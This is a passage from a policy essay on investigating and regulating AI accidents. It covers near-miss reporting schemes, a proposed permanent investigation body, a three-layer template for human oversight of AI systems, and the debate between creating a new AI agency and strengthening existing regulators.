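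Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits general-purpose AI, and they are probably right about chatbots. The model looks more promising for physical systems, because the people who see the failures often belong to a recognisable occupation. Surgeons, control-room operators and the staff who advise driverless cars could each have their own reporting scheme. The driverless-car staff would especially need protection, because they would be reporting on their own employer.

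Such a scheme could be useful even if most people never took part. One estimate from healthcare is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If that ratio held for a warehouse robot and workers reported only 5% of near misses, there would be

300 × 0.05 = 15

reports for each injury. The ratio may be very different for robots, but 15 accounts of the same sudden turn would be a far better warning than one broken arm.

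Confidential reports can't replace mandatory ones. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to combine the two, because people stop volunteering information if it may lead to a fine. They also cite a study of mandatory reporting, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

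### A permanent investigation body

NASA relies on voluntary reports, while accident investigators can collect evidence themselves. The usual model for such investigators is the NTSB. Wei and Heim think people are more willing to cooperate with it because it has no regulatory power and lets companies and outside experts take part. Stein and colleagues cite research that credits such bodies with sharp falls in transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. Better vehicles and medical care may explain some of the decline.

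The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed an American investigator for software, the National Algorithms Safety Board. Existing investigators handle some AI cases. The US National Transportation Safety Board is examining how Waymo's cars passed school buses, and Britain has created inspectors for automated vehicles, though their powers are not yet in force. Neither group covers surgical tools, home robots or AI agents that act through websites.

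A permanent investigative body could notice when the same fault causes accidents in different industries. If the same general model runs a warehouse robot and a hospital robot, a workplace inspector and a medical regulator might each treat an injury as an isolated case. The body could also keep the few specialists who know how to examine a model on staff, instead of hiring consultants after every accident.

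The cost of an AI investigation body would depend on how many cases it took. The NTSB, which covers aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents, has roughly 400 staff and spends about $140 million a year. An AI body could start much smaller by sending a few specialists to join existing investigations. An aviation or medical investigator would still lead each case, which would answer the objection that the new body would duplicate existing investigators' work.

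Companies may resist handing over model details that competitors want, and armed forces would almost certainly prevent a civilian body from investigating cases like Minab. Slow investigations are another weakness. A body that takes two years to explain a fault in software that changes every month would need to publish urgent warnings before it finished.

### Who watches, and with what authority

Investigators also need a clear account of what the people overseeing an AI system were supposed to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template that separates oversight into three layers. The table applies this template to the paper's example of software that looks for bleeding on brain scans.

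| Layer | Who watches | With what | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The scan, with the AI's marks and probability score | Correct the report for one patient |
| Systemic | Safety officers and developers | Trends across many patients | Redesign or retrain the model |
| Compliance | The hospital's compliance officer | Patient reports and legal requirements | Require retraining |

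At each layer, the person needs to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the skill and authority to act, and an action that can still work in the time left. Waymo's remote agent in the January school-bus case had the authority to answer, so the remedy depends on which earlier step failed. Agents would need a better view if the information was missing, more time if the agent overlooked the stop arms, or better training if the agent misunderstood them.

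Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers define effective oversight as oversight that reduces harm, but these trials tested only whether the template helped people think through their arrangements. They also warn that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, so giving someone the job of overseer can create an illusion of control.

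### A new agency or stronger existing ones?

Most of these proposals need a public body that can demand data and understand it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States has accumulated "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technology. They want Congress to create an expert technology agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data.

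Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a lighter alternative modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and that an industry body for AI would have no such laws or oversight. The campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with both.

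The case for existing regulators is stronger for machines than for AI in general. A robot arm's safety depends on its brakes, its speed and the people around it as well as its model, and safety inspectors already understand most of these. The FDA can keep a medical device off the market, and California's DMV took Waymo off freeways in days. A new agency would need years to build similar expertise, and companies could exploit disputes over which agency was in charge.

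But existing regulators have lost some of their few AI specialists, and none clearly covers cases where a humanoid robot injures a shopper or an AI agent sends the police a false tip.

For cars, medical devices and factory machines, giving current regulators more staff and access to a shared laboratory that can examine models would be quicker than creating a new agency. Congress could set up the laboratory without first deciding whether to create that agency. A new regulator would be most useful for general-purpose agents, which can book a locksmith, contact the police and adjust a building's heating on the same day.
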